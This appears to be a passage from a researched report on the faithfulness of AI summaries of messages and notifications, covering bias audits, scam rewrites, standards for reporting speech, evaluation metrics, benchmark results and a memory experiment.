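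In the texts that paired two professions, such as surgeon and nurse, with an ambiguous pronoun, 77 per cent of the summaries attached the pronoun to one person. Of those, 67 per cent followed gender stereotypes, with "she" going to the nurse and "he" to the surgeon. So about 52 summaries in every 100 followed a stereotype, 25 went against one and 23 left the matter open. Random choices would have matched the stereotype half the time, so 67 per cent is evidence of bias. The Decoder reports that the model's choices closely tracked the share of women in each profession in the United States. That might make them decent guesses about strangers, but they would still be guesses. Summaries that followed the stereotype and summaries that went against it were equally unfaithful, because the original text was ambiguous.

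The other set covered eight further social dimensions, including age, disability, nationality, religion and sexual orientation. When the model invented a link between a statement and one of the two people in the text, 72 per cent of the links followed a stereotype. In one scenario, the text did not specify which of two panelists was unfamiliar with the topic, and the model's summary identified the panelist of short stature. In others, the model linked a Syrian student to terrorism and labelled a pregnant applicant unfit for work.

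Google's smaller Gemma3-1B invented a link in only 6 per cent of cases, and 59 per cent of those inventions were stereotyped, a lower share than for Apple's model. Per 100 texts, that is roughly 11 stereotyped inventions for Apple's model and between 3 and 4 for Google's. AI Forensics concluded that the task itself doesn't make such errors unavoidable, which seems right. These figures don't show that Gemma is the better summariser, since a model can also avoid inventing things by copying more of the source.

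AI Forensics also tested what the model kept when it summarised. It wrote 200 fictitious news stories, each in four versions that differed in the main character's stated ethnicity, and had the model summarise every version ten times. That gave 8,000 summaries, 2,000 for each ethnicity.

| Ethnicity stated in the story | Summaries that kept it |
|---|---|
| White | 53% |
| Black | 64% |
| Hispanic | 86% |
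| Asian | 89% |

Each of these summaries can be faithful on its own, whether it drops "white" or keeps "Asian". The fault appears only when the summaries are compared, because the model treats being white as a detail to cut for space and being Asian as part of the story. The same is true of the BBC headlines, where the model cut men's first names more often than women's. Research links being called by surname alone to higher perceived status.

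It is unclear how well these results apply to real phones. The test texts were artificial and reached the model through Apple's developer tools. AppleInsider considers the deliberately ambiguous pronouns the biggest flaw in the research, because real messages may not contain them. That is a fair objection to using 77 per cent as an error rate, since earlier messages in a real chat usually make clear who "she" is, and people reading the test sentences would often guess too. It is a weaker objection to the finding that the model tends to resolve ambiguities in the text. The audit also predates the models that Apple released with iOS 27 in September 2026, so the current rates could be quite different.

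### A faithful rewrite of a lie

*Apple's new AI feature rewords scam messages* (Crikey, 2025) reports that in January 2025 an Australian it calls Steve saw a highlighted notification on his recently updated iPhone that "Income Tax 751.23 AUD" for November and December 2024 was "pending preparation for Lodgement". The phone had summarised a scam email about lodging an income statement with the tax office and marked it as a priority. Jeremy Howard, an honorary professor at the University of Queensland, posted a screenshot of another scam email that his phone had marked as a priority, described in the summary as being for security purposes. A third person's phone had summarised a fake text from the American postal service.

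If Steve's summary matched what the scammers had written, it was faithful but false, like "Last train 11.40", and nobody expects a summariser to check tax claims. But Steve thought the original was an obvious scam. Odd phrasing, clumsy layout and a strange address make a scam obvious, and a tidy summary in the phone's own type removes them all. Daswin De Silva, a professor at La Trobe University, told Crikey that summaries could make people more likely to fall for scams by removing the signs of legitimacy, so that genuine and fraudulent messages look the same. He had not tested this in an experiment, but the mechanism is plausible. Australians reported losing $2.7 billion to scams in 2023.

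The wording "Email claims you owe income tax" would have avoided part of the harm by attributing the claim to the sender, and it takes no more room. It would still omit the clues, which are the most useful part of a scam message. The reader is the one who needs the original preserved here, since the scammer gains from the polish and would not object to losing the clues.

### Three older standards for reporting speech

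Long before phones could paraphrase messages, people had to work out how far they may change someone else's words and still claim to report them. A philosopher, a libel court and the regulators of court interpreters reached different answers, largely because they had different purposes.

In *On Saying That* (1968), the philosopher Donald Davidson analyzed the logic of sentences such as "Galileo said that the earth moves". He read this sentence as two utterances, "Galileo said that" and "The earth moves", with the word "that" pointing to the second. The report is true if the reporter's utterance of "The earth moves" matches something Galileo uttered, which makes the two of them "samesayers". The reporter's words, as the reporter uses them, must have the same import as Galileo's had when he used them, but they needn't be the same words or even in the same language.

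On this view, a reporter can go wrong by repeating someone exactly. Davidson imagines a man who says there is a hippopotamus in the refrigerator, then explains that it is roundish, has a wrinkled skin and costs a dime, and that he squeezes two or three for breakfast. It becomes clear that by "hippopotamus" he means an orange, and anyone who still reports that he has a hippopotamus in the refrigerator has misreported him. The mother back from her hike is a milder case, since she didn't mean "killed" literally. Davidson also held that where one report of a person's words is right, others that differ substantially in meaning will be right too. Her text therefore has a range of acceptable summaries, but one that describes a suicide attempt is far outside that range.

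Davidson's idea of samesaying, which matches the content of two utterances, is less help with omissions, because someone who passes on one of the ten things Galileo said that day has reported him truly. It also doesn't clearly require a rewrite to keep a joke as a joke, because Davidson allows that one speaker may be asserting while the other is playing. He left open how far the word "said" implies assertion.

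Later philosophers have disputed the account. Biro (2021), in *What Galileo Said*, points out that "Galileo said that the Earth moved" is a correct report even though "the Earth moved", uttered on its own, doesn't match what Galileo said. He argues that the two halves of the report therefore can't be as independent as Davidson needs them to be. This objection is much more of a problem for Davidson's grammar than for the plain idea that a report should match its original in import. Cresswell (2000), in *How Do We Know What Galileo Said?*, concludes that samesaying is pragmatic, not semantic, which would make it depend on the occasion as well as on the meanings of the words. That view suits notifications rather well, because whether "Pie done within the hour" repeats what a fiancée wrote depends on whether she was also asking for a trip to the store.

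Janet Malcolm wrote a long article for The New Yorker about Jeffrey Masson, a psychoanalyst who had lost his job at the Sigmund Freud Archives, and put lengthy speeches by him in quotation marks. He sued for libel, and six passages were still in dispute when the case reached the Supreme Court. None of the six appeared in identical form in more than forty hours of taped interviews. Masson argued that a writer who knowingly changes a quotation, beyond correcting grammar or syntax, has published a falsehood. A lower court had instead protected any quotation that was a "rational interpretation" of what the speaker had said.

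The majority in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Masson v. New Yorker Magazine, Inc.* (1991) rejected both rules. It held that changing someone's words amounts to knowing falsehood only if the change results in "a material change in the meaning conveyed by the statement". That meaning includes what the manner of expression conveys and what readers can infer from the fact that the person said such a thing. The majority also quoted an older libel formula, under which a statement is false if it would have "a different effect on the mind of the reader" from the truth.

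The justices then compared the passages with the tapes. Malcolm quoted Masson as saying he took the middle name Moussaieff because "it sounded better", when on tape he had said he "just liked it". The justices found that difference immaterial, but thought a jury could find the other five material. One of those five involved mainly a deletion. In the article, the head of the archives urges Masson to keep quiet about his dismissal because it is "the honorable thing to do", and Masson comments that the head of the archives had the wrong man. On the tape, the head of the archives had also told Masson that he would save face and might get his job back. Without those inducements, Masson seems to be refusing to act honourably, when he had turned down something closer to a bargain. A summariser that drops one reason out of three can misrepresent someone in the same way.

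Justice Byron White, joined by Justice Antonin Scalia, objected that under the majority's rule "the reporter may lie a little, but not too much". He argued that a writer unsure of the exact words can always report them without quotation marks. Masson eventually lost. According to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Masson v. New Yorker Magazine*, the jury in a second trial found that some statements were false and one was defamatory, but that Malcolm had not written them with the recklessness libel requires.

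The case offers ideas for notifications but isn't much of a legal precedent for them. It concerned a public figure's reputation and changes that a writer had allegedly made knowingly or recklessly, whereas changing $4.27 to $427 in a notification doesn't harm anyone's reputation.

The Judicial Council of California's *Professional Standards and Ethics for California Court Interpreters* (2013) requires interpreters to retain "every single element of information" in a form as close to verbatim as natural English allows. They may not change "uh-huh" to "yes", "yes" to "yes, I did", or "I, I, I didn't see it" to "I didn't see it". They also may not add "I think" or "probably", or convert a witness's metres into feet. If a word could mean two things in context, the interpreter tells the court, and the judge will usually have somebody ask the witness.

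These rules exist because the judge and jury rely entirely on the interpretation to decide whether to believe a witness. Hesitation and clumsiness are evidence, so an interpreter who removes them is tampering with evidence. The same reasoning applies almost exactly to the scam email.

Other interpreter codes differ in emphasis. The *Florida Rules for Certification and Regulation of Spoken Language Court Interpreters* (2016) forbid "summarizing" and require interpreters to keep even apparent misstatements and ambiguities. Florida's interpreters should also convey a speaker's emotional emphasis without acting it out. The U.S. Courts' *Standards for Performance and Professional Responsibility for Contract Court Interpreters* require interpreters to preserve the level of language and correct any of their own errors they discover during the proceeding. Iowa's *Interpreters' Code of Conduct* (2017)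 is a little looser. It asks for the "closest natural equivalent" of the message and forbids changes to its meaning.

The table applies all three standards to the examples.

| Rewrite | Davidson: same import? | U.S. Supreme Court: immaterial change? | Interpreters: nothing added, omitted or altered? |
|---|---|---|---|
| $4.27 order becomes $427 | No | No, though no reputation is at stake | No |
| Joke about a hike becomes a suicide attempt | No, "killed" never meant killing | No | No |
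| Break-up becomes a status line | Roughly, for the two points it keeps | Arguable, since the manner has gone | No, the accusation and the register are missing |
| Scam email becomes a tidy tax notice | Yes | No, if judged by the effect on the reader | No, the writer now seems more competent |
| One of two clients tests positive; the summary picks the gay client | No | No | No, the ambiguity had to stay |

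Every entry in the interpreters' column is "no", and the harmless shortening of the text about the pie would get a "no" too. No summary can satisfy a rule against omitting anything. But a reader who sees a nine-word line for a long email on a lock screen knows that the phone has left things out, and can open the email to find them. The reader can't tell from the line that a claim in it is new. So it makes sense to relax the interpreters' rule on omissions, within limits, and keep their rule on additions and alterations.

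### A working test for material change

A change is material if a person who read only the rewrite would act differently, or hold different beliefs about something that matters to the actual reader or the sender, than if they had read the whole original message. The test assumes a sensible person who knows the sender as well as the actual reader does, and who would have seen the original with its thread, its layout and the sender's address.

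The assumption that the second copy never opens the message may look harsh, but some real readers won't open it either.

Most of the examples are easy to judge with this test. The copy who sees "$427" contacts the bookseller or the bank. The copy who sees "House flooded" may start driving home. The copy who sees "New Balance" mistakes a medical bill for mail from a shoe shop and ignores it. The copy who sees only the tidy tax notice might pay, while the copy who sees the original email deletes it. The scam summary therefore materially changes the message, even if every claim in it is faithful.

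Unfaithful rewrites can also be harmless when they are too absurd to believe. The journalist who received the line about Zendaya's dad had sent the clip himself and would not have believed the summary. "House flooded" was more dangerous because the message came from a family with a blocked drain, which made a flood plausible.

An omission is acceptable unless the missing part would have made a difference. Dropping an allergy warning from a dinner invitation is material, but dropping "in case you want to run to the store" from a text about a pie probably isn't. The break-up text is a closer case. Spreen would know from either version that the relationship was over and that the sender wanted her things, but he would learn only from the original that she couldn't believe what he had just done, and he would probably reply differently. That makes the lost accusation material, unless he already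 knew exactly what she was angry about. The lost tone is harder to judge. Spreen didn't entirely mind being spared it, but she had chosen to write that way, and reasonable people will disagree about whose preference should count.

The test checks one message at a time, so it can't detect patterns across many summaries. A summary that drops "white" passes, and so does one that keeps "Asian", even if the model keeps one far more often than the other across thousands of summaries. Detecting such a pattern requires changing a single detail in otherwise identical texts and counting how often the model keeps it. AI Forensics used 8,000 summaries to do this.

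## How faithfulness is measured and how well summaries score

The test for material change requires comparing a rewrite with the original message. Makers often see neither text, so they and outside researchers run a summariser on sample messages beforehand and score its summaries. They use several scoring methods, and the same summary can do well on one and badly on another.

An invented chat shows where they differ. Nina sends her brother four messages. Their father's eye appointment is at 3 tomorrow, the clinic has moved to Mill Road, his forms are in the blue folder, and "I'm not free to drive him". Her brother had assumed that she would drive, so the last message is the one that matters. Suppose his phone shows one of these summaries:

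- The false line: "Nina is free to drive Dad to the clinic tomorrow"
- The incomplete line: "Dad has eye appointment at 3 tomorrow, forms in blue folder"

The chat supports everything in the incomplete line, but either line could leave their father without a lift.

### Counting shared words

The oldest measures still in wide use compare a summary with one that a person wrote, called the reference. Suppose the reference is "Nina is not free to drive Dad to the clinic tomorrow". ROUGE-1, the simplest of a family of measures from 2004, counts the words that the two texts share:

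P (precision) = shared words ÷ words in the summary

R (recall) = shared words ÷ words in the reference

F1 = 2PR ÷ (P + R)

All ten words of the false line appear in the eleven-word reference, so its precision is 1, its recall 0.91 and its F1 0.95. The incomplete line shares only "Dad" and "tomorrow" with the reference, so its F1 is 0.18. ROUGE-1 gives the false line a nearly perfect score because dropping "not" lowers the score no more than dropping "the" would. An accurate paraphrase, "Nina cannot take your father tomorrow", would get an F1 of 0.24.

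The variants don't help much. ROUGE-2 counts pairs of neighbouring words and gives the false line 0.84. ROUGE-L finds the longest sequence of words that appears in the same order in both texts, allowing gaps, and gives the line 0.95 again. BERTScore compares words using a language model's numerical representations of them, so "father" can partly match "Dad". This is fairer to paraphrases, but every word in the false line still has an obvious match in the reference.

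Zhang, Celikyilmaz and colleagues tested these measures on work email in *EMAILSUM* (2021). They collected 2,549 email threads, paid people to write two summaries of each, one under 30 words and one under 100, and trained models on the results. Raters then judged a sample of the models' summaries. The best correlation between an automatic score and the raters' judgement was 0.14, where 1 would be perfect agreement. With 100 examples, that is statistically indistinguishable from zero. One training technique raised the ROUGE scores of short summaries, yet raters preferred the simpler model's summaries by 138 comparisons to 120.

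The raters noticed two frequent faults that hardly affect a word count. The models often missed what a sender was trying to do. In one thread, Om sent round the minutes of a meeting, but the summary left that out and reported one detail from the first item. The models also confused who had told what to whom. The same summary said that Om had told his colleague Nihar about three weeks spent redefining a language, when Om was reporting what Nihar had told the meeting. In another thread, Diana confirmed that an installer contained two fixes, but the summary attributed the confirmation to Nilesh. Those models are long obsolete, but a phone made much the same mistake three years later, when it reported another player's story as being about Rafael Nadal.

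### Entailment and question answering

Measuring faithfulness means comparing a summary with its source, so it doesn't require a reference summary. An entailment model estimates the probability that one text entails another. Given the whole chat and the false line, a good model should return a low probability, because Nina's last message contradicts the line. It should return a high probability for the incomplete line.

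Some versions compare each sentence of the summary with each sentence of the source, keep the best match, and average the results over the n sentences of the summary:

E = (1/n) × Σ over summary sentences j of [max over source sentences i of p(i entails j)]

This works reasonably well for news articles, where most sentences make sense alone, but badly for chats. "I'm not free to drive him" names neither Nina nor her father, so by itself it doesn't entail even the reference. The incomplete line combines two messages, and neither entails all of it. A phone maker using this version would reject good summaries unless the model also received the rest of the conversation and the senders' names.

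Question-answering measures use one model to write questions about the summary and a second to answer each question, once from the summary and once from the source. The score is the share of answers that match. For the false line, the questions might be "Who is free to drive Dad?" and "When is Dad going to the clinic?" The answer to the first is "Nina" in the summary but "nobody" in the chat, while the answer to the second is the same in both, so the score is 0.5. An inaccurate answering model could still answer "Nina" from the chat, since she is the only person there who mentions driving, and the measure would then miss the error.

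The incomplete line scores 1 because every question drawn from it has the same answer in the chat. The omission shows up only if the questions come from the chat, such as "Is Nina free to drive Dad?", which can't be answered from the incomplete line.

### Claim by claim

Most recent work splits a summary into short claims and checks each one against the source. Lakara, Shi and Silavong (2026), in *TrueBrief*, define the faithfulness score as:

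F = supported claims ÷ all claims in the summary

The false line makes two claims, that Nina is free to drive Dad and that Dad is going to the clinic tomorrow. Only the second has support, so F is 0.5. Both claims in the incomplete line have support, so F is 1.

This is a kind of precision, and a summariser can score well on it by writing very little. Lakara and colleagues found that faithfulness tended to fall as summaries grew longer, and that very short summaries could score highly while being of little use. Completeness needs a separate count that starts from the source. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Multi-Dimensional Empirical Study of LLMs for Conversation Summarization*, measure it as the recall of key facts:

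C = key facts that the summary conveys ÷ all key facts in the source

If each of Nina's four messages contains one key fact, the incomplete line conveys two of them and its C is 0.5, which reflects that something is missing. But the reference conveys only the fact about driving, so its C is 0.25. Plain recall therefore ranks the incomplete line above the reference, even though the incomplete line leaves out the crucial message about driving.

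Combining the two scores doesn't solve this. Lakara and colleagues average completeness and faithfulness, (C + F) ÷ 2, using an AI's grade for completeness rather than a count of facts. With the counts above, the incomplete line scores higher on this average than the reference, 0.75 to 0.63.

A better remedy is to give each fact a weight and score a summary by the share of the total weight it conveys. If the message about driving has a weight of 7 and the others 1 each, the reference scores 0.7 and the incomplete line 0.2. But somebody has to set the weights, and only Nina's brother knows what he had assumed about the lift. In the study by Zhou and colleagues, an AI model proposed the key facts and reviewed its own list, and four of the researchers then decided about the facts it had rejected. The final lists averaged 8.6 key facts per everyday chat, far more than a lock-screen line can hold.

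The table shows what each measure would give if it worked perfectly.

| Measure | False line | Incomplete line | Reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-1 (F1) | 0.95 | 0.18 | 1 |
| Entailment by the whole chat | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Question answering, questions from the summary | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| Share of supported claims | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| Completeness, equal weights | 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Completeness, driving weighted 7 to 1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.7 |

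### Why one line gives a coarse score

A line with one claim can only have a faithfulness score of 0 or 1, and a line with two claims can only score 0, 0.5 or 1. The score also depends on how the checker splits the line into claims. The false line scores 0 if the checker treats it as a single claim, but 0.67 if the checker splits it into three (Nina is free to drive, Dad is going to the clinic, the trip is tomorrow), although it is equally misleading either way.

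A figure such as 95 per cent can therefore only describe many summaries together, and it is easy to misread. If a share f of claims has support, each summary makes k claims, and errors are independent, then the share of summaries with no unsupported claim is f to the power of k. At 95 per cent, 90 in 100 two-claim summaries would be free of error. The summaries that Zhou and colleagues studied averaged about 22 claims, and at that length only 32 in 100 would be free of error. Real errors probably cluster, which would raise the second figure.

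Rare errors also take a large sample to measure. The number of lines needed to estimate an error rate p to within a margin d, with 95 per cent confidence, is roughly:

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) ÷ d²

Measuring an error rate near 2 per cent to within half a percentage point takes about 3,000 lines. At that rate, a test of 100 lines would typically find between zero and five errors, so it could hardly distinguish a summariser with a 2 per cent error rate from one with a 4 per cent rate.

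### AI judges

In recent studies, an AI judge usually decides whether the chat supports a claim. The judge is a large language model that receives the source, the summary and grading instructions. In the simplest version, it gives one overall grade from 1 to 5. The incomplete line might get a 4 for accuracy or a 2 for missing the point, and readers couldn't tell the reason from the number alone.

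AI grades of summaries match human scores more closely when the grader answers more detailed questions. Song, Yun and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Summarize from LLM-generated Feedback*, compared four kinds of AI grade with human scores for the same summaries. The correlation was 0.36 for a single overall grade from a small model and 0.47 for one from a larger model. It rose to 0.59 when the larger model graded faithfulness, completeness and conciseness separately, and to 0.65 when it checked individual sentences and key facts.

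They then used each kind of grade to train a summariser with 8 billion parameters. Training on the small model's overall grades lowered the summariser's faithfulness from 86 per cent to 84. Training on the detailed grades raised it to 93 per cent, level with an untuned model almost nine times as large. A developer that trains on a bad measure may therefore make its summariser less faithful without seeing the decline in its score.

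Even the better judges are unreliable on single claims. In Min, Lee and colleagues' *Towards Multi-dimensional Evaluation of LLM Summarization across Domains and Languages* (2025), four AI judges' faithfulness scores for English summaries correlated with human annotators' scores at between 0.55 and 0.67. Claude 3.5 Sonnet also scored its own summaries higher than the other judges did, while Llama 3.1 scored its own lower.

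A year later Zhou and colleagues reported a balanced accuracy of 0.871 for their chosen judge, DeepSeek-V3.2, against 0.774 for the older GPT-4o. Balanced accuracy averages the share of supported claims that the judge accepts and the share of unsupported claims that it rejects, so guessing would give 0.5. The judge rejected only about one claim in twenty across the whole study, so it must accept nearly all the supported ones. If it accepts 98 per cent of them, it rejects only about 76 per cent of the unsupported claims. Wrong acceptances and wrong rejections partly cancel out in an average over thousands of summaries, but that doesn't help a person who wants to know whether one particular line is true.

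### Human labels have faults too

Researchers test AI judges against human labels, but these also contain errors, some of which come from AI. In one earlier dataset, annotators saw an AI's verdict on each sentence before giving their own. Two experts rechecked a sample for Min and colleagues and found that about 80 per cent of the labels were accurate, and that 95 per cent of the wrong ones matched the AI's verdict. Annotators who instead saw AI-written arguments on both sides were 93 per cent accurate.

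People are also lenient towards a summary that is mostly right. Under the strict rule, one unsupported claim makes the whole summary unfaithful, so its score is that of its worst part. Zhang, Feng and Zhou (2026), in *Averaging Bias*, tested whether people follow this rule when they give a whole summary a single label. They had five AI judges score every sentence of the summaries in four public collections, then checked whether the human labels followed the lowest score or the average. The average fitted better for all five judges in two collections and for three of the five in the other two.

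In one collection, 40 per cent of the summaries that people had passed contained at least one sentence that all five judges rejected. In the other three collections, the figures were 2, 7 and 14 per cent. A person rechecked a sample of the rejected sentences against the sources and agreed with the judges about at least half of them in every collection, and about 89 per cent in one.

A one-sentence summary's lowest score is also its average, so Zhang and colleagues left such summaries out of the main test. However, they found the same leniency when they split single sentences into claims. It can easily arise with stacked notifications too. The BBC alert about Luigi Mangione, with one false item out of three, scores 0.67 if averaged and 0 under the strict rule. The strict rule is the better guide to whether the BBC had grounds for complaint.

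### Apple's grades before launch

Apple used people to grade its summaries before the first release and published the results in 2024 in *Apple Intelligence Foundation Language Models*. The graders were full-time employees with degrees in writing-related subjects. They compared each summary with the original text and with Apple's specification, and marked five qualities as good, neutral or poor:

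- composition, meaning grammar, punctuation, spelling and brevity
- comprehensiveness, or whether the summary captures the essential points and any action the reader should take
- groundedness, Apple's term for faithfulness, which rules out exaggerated, inferred, inaccurate or invented details
- following instructions, which covers the style and format of each feature
- harmfulness, under Apple's own list of unsafe content

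Apple rated a summary as poor if any of its five marks was poor, and as good only if all five were good. Ordinary labellers tend to relax this strict rule. The results below are for the small on-device model with its summarisation adapter, and the neutral share is calculated from the other two.

| What the model summarised | Good | Neutral | Poor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Messages | 63.0% | 21.1% | 15.9% |
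| Notifications | 74.9% | 15.1% | 10.0% |
| Emails | 71.3% | 21.5% | 7.2% |

About one in six message summaries was poor by Apple's own standard. Apple released the feature anyway, perhaps because its model compared well with other small models. Of the four models tested, Apple's adapter had the largest share of good summaries and the smallest share of poor ones for messages and notifications. For emails, one of the other models had a smaller share of poor summaries, 4.5 per cent.

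These rates include more than unfaithful summaries, because a true summary also counts as poor if it is clumsy or in the wrong format. At most 10 per cent of the notification summaries can have been poor on groundedness, and the true share could be much smaller. However, a summary with a slightly exaggerated detail might have been rated "neutral". Apple didn't break down the results by quality or say how many summaries it tested. Both lines about Nina's father would presumably be poor under Apple's rule, the false one for groundedness and the incomplete one for comprehensiveness, but the published totals don't distinguish these faults from each other or from punctuation mistakes.

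Apple has since published less about summaries. In its June 2026 overview of the new models, Apple says it evaluated every feature built on them but gives feature-level results only for synthetic voices and dictation. It presumably has newer grades for notification summaries. Apple promises a technical report with updated evaluations "later this summer" but doesn't say whether the report will include those grades.

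### How well current models summarise conversations

Zhou and colleagues ran the largest recent test of conversation summaries. They gave 28 models 1,800 conversations, including 300 everyday chats, with the instruction "Summarize the above conversation". Overall, between 91.0 and 96.4 per cent of the models' claims were supported.

Everyday chats had the lowest faithfulness for most models, with scores from 88.7 to 93.9 per cent. Length can't be the reason, because meeting transcripts were almost fifty times as long and models made fewer unsupported claims about them. Zhou and colleagues attribute the lower scores to everyday talk being informal and open-ended. That seems plausible, because friends leave out what they both already know, which gives a model more gaps to fill.

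Completeness in everyday chats ranged from 57 to 86 per cent. Models that reason before answering usually captured more of the key facts, but they were no more faithful and sometimes less so. With reasoning, the largest Qwen3 model's completeness across all conversations rose from 59.8 to 68.9 per cent, while its faithfulness fell from 95.3 to 93.9 per cent. Anyone choosing a model for lock screens would have to decide whether missing facts or unfaithful statements are worse, and reasoning would also be slow on a phone.

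In *DIAL-SUMMER* (Ramnath, Chitsazan and colleagues, 2026), trained annotators checked 192 summaries of chats between a person and an AI assistant for ten kinds of error. Llama 3.3 70B had written the summaries. The annotators found at least one changed or invented element in 70.3 per cent of them. This result is compatible with the scores above 90 per cent, which are percentages of claims rather than of summaries. As calculated above, even if 95 per cent of claims had support, about 68 in 100 summaries with 22 claims each would contain an error.

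The ten kinds of error include several that have already appeared on phones. A summary may attribute words to the wrong speaker, link the wrong items together, or turn a question into a statement. In 20.8 per cent of the summaries, the model presented a speaker's claim as fact, as an iPhone did when it summarised a scam email as a tax notice. Summaries also skipped a whole turn of the conversation in 29.7 per cent of cases, most often one in the middle. AI judges did only moderately well when Ramnath and colleagues gave them the same task.

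These results don't give an error rate for message summaries on a phone. Every conversation in the larger study had at least 128 tokens, whereas Nina's four messages have around 40. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and better ones now exist. The studies also didn't require one-line summaries. Shorter summaries contain fewer claims that could be false, but the length limit makes a model more likely to drop words that keep a claim true.

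### Small models

Most models in that comparison are far too large for a phone. *TrueBrief* reports results for four sizes of one model family, Qwen2.5, which are closer to what a phone can run. An AI judge, GPT-4o, scored their faithfulness.

| Parameters | ROUGE-1 | Faithfulness | Faithfulness after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 0.40 | 0.72 | 0.77 |
| 1.5 billion | 0.41 | 0.81 | 0.86 |
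| 3 billion | 0.47 | 0.91 | 0.93 |
| 7 billion | 0.47 | 0.95 | 0.96 |

Among small models, the share of unsupported claims falls from 9 to 5 per cent as size increases from 3 to 7 billion parameters. ROUGE-1 doesn't change, so anyone relying on it would miss the improvement.

The last column shows the effect of training on pairs of summaries. Each pair consisted of a good summary and a copy that Lakara and colleagues had corrupted by replacing names and other details with false ones and inserting material that wasn't in the source. Training made the model more likely to write good summaries and less likely to write corrupted ones. The gains were largest for the smallest models. Corrupting the copies too heavily reduced the benefit, probably because the model could then learn to distinguish the two by style instead of accuracy.

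The researchers also tested whether a detector could spot a small model's errors from the model's internal activity as it wrote, which would suit a phone because it needs no second model. With the 3-billion-parameter model, the detector caught 68 per cent of the summaries that the judge labelled unfaithful, but 52 per cent of its alarms were false. A phone that used it to withhold doubtful summaries would still show about a third of the unfaithful ones. The detector did better on the smallest model, which makes more obvious mistakes.

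### Models against human writers

*Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2026) compared human summaries of longer documents with those of five leading models from early 2026, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. Raters ranked all six summaries of each document without knowing who or what had written them. They placed the human summary above any given model's in 66 to 90 per cent of comparisons, depending on the model and the type of document.

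The separate grades explain why other studies have found the opposite. On a five-point scale, people scored 0.17 to 0.51 points higher on informativeness and faithfulness, but GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.13 to 0.25 points higher on coherence. Raters who only pick a favourite may therefore be rewarding smooth prose.

Liu and colleagues also object to counting every addition to the source as an error, because human writers often add true background that helps the reader. On summaries of scientific papers, human-written summaries scored below the models' when checkers used only the source, but their scores recovered when checkers could consult other evidence. This is a good argument for science journalism, but an unsolicited rewrite of someone's text message should be judged against the original message alone, because even a true addition attributes to the sender something they didn't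 say.

A checker can easily miss lost qualifications. In *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (2025), Uwe Peters and Benjamin Chin-Yee compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original scientific texts. They looked for conclusions broader than the original's, as when a finding that a treatment "was effective in this study" becomes "is effective". DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and Llama 3.3 broadened conclusions in 26 to 73 per cent of cases, even when the instructions asked for accuracy. In a direct comparison, the odds of an overbroad conclusion were nearly five times as high in the models' summaries as in human-written ones.

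The percentages won't apply to summaries on a phone, because scientific abstracts contain more careful qualifications than most text messages and those models are now old. But the same type of error appears on phones, as in Google's AI headline "AMD GPU tops Nvidia", which is an overbroad conclusion.

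## What readers take from a summary they only glance at

An error rate includes every inaccurate rewrite, whether or not the reader believes it. Spotting the error and opening the message takes a few seconds, but a reader who misses it may leave their father without a lift to the clinic. How often readers catch these errors depends on how they read a lock screen, and the experiments on AI summaries provide only indirect evidence about that.

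### A few seconds and nothing to compare

Glance reading means reading a line just long enough to decide whether it needs attention, without opening the message behind it. The ten words "Nina is free to drive Dad to the clinic tomorrow" should take about two and a half seconds to read, an estimate based on an ordinary reading speed of about 240 words a minute rather than on measurements of people looking at phones. Apple's and Google's guides to their summaries don't include data on how long users look at a summary or how often they then open the original.

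A reader who doesn't open the message can still catch an error if the line is absurd, like the one about Zendaya's dad, or if it contradicts something they already know. Neither applies to Nina's brother, because the false line matches what he had assumed. Omissions are even harder to catch, because a dinner invitation that has lost its allergy warning looks the same as one that never had a warning.

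### When the reader saw the event first

Already knowing the facts should protect readers well. In *AI-Enabled Human Memory Manipulation* (2026), Mattea Sim, Yael Eiger and Tadayoshi Kohno tested how well it protects people who have watched the event that the summary describes.

They began with the mistakes AI summaries make. They used two 25-second animated clips in which a red car approaches a junction, turns right and hits a pedestrian, who falls and gets up. The only important difference is that one junction has a stop sign and the other a yield sign. ChatGPT-5.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite each summarised each clip five times, with instructions to be factual and neutral, to write at least 300 words and to invent nothing.

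Each of the 20 summaries contained between seven and 21 errors, and 19 of them left out the collision. The researchers had listed 19 central details in advance, and the models omitted 51.6 per cent of them on average. Sixty per cent of the summaries also included things that were not in the clip, such as extra vehicles. According to SmarterArticles' *AI Summaries Rewrite Memory* (2026), one summary described the pedestrian as shifting position slightly but never entering the road.

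We can infer very little from these figures about rewrites of text messages, because a model has to recognise a collision in a video before it can report it, while a phone that shortens a text already has the sender's words. Two clips are also too few to estimate an error rate for video. But someone who hadn't seen the clip could have read 300 fluent words about a car and a pedestrian without suspecting that the main event was missing.

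For the second part, 360 American adults from Prolific, an online panel, watched one of the clips. Between 24 and 48 hours later, they read a summary of it and answered 12 two-choice questions about the video. *Ошибочные резюме ИИ могут искажать воспоминания о событиях* (Хусаинов, 2026), which is in Russian, gives the fullest account of the numbers and reports that 331 people finished both sessions and 328 passed the attention checks. The researchers chose one of ChatGPT's better summaries and edited it so that some people read about the sign they had seen and others about the wrong one. Because the researchers planted the error, the experiment can't show how often a model's own mistakes mislead people.

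Among people who read the accurate summary, 83.6 per cent picked the right sign, compared with 44.8 per cent of those who read the misleading one. The odds of a right answer were about six times as high with the accurate summary, and a gap that size would arise by chance less than once in a thousand tries. Guessing would have given 50 per cent, so it looks as though some people chose the wrong sign because they had just read about it.

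Neuroscience News' *Flawed AI Summaries Distort Eyewitness Memory* (2026) describes these percentages as accuracy on "key scene details", but they come from one question, so the damage sounds wider than it was. On the other 11 questions, people averaged 91.4 per cent, and 96.6 per cent remembered that the accident happened in daytime, which the summary didn't mention. The participants remembered the clip well except for the one detail that was wrong in the summary. It made no significant difference whether they believed that an AI or a professional transcriber had written the text, which matters for labels.

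The gap of 39 percentage points probably overstates the harm, because it also includes any help that the accurate summary gave to people who had forgotten the sign. The test also does not distinguish a changed memory from a missing one, since someone who never noticed the sign could sensibly go along with the text. The distinction hardly matters for a person acting on a message, because they have the wrong idea either way.

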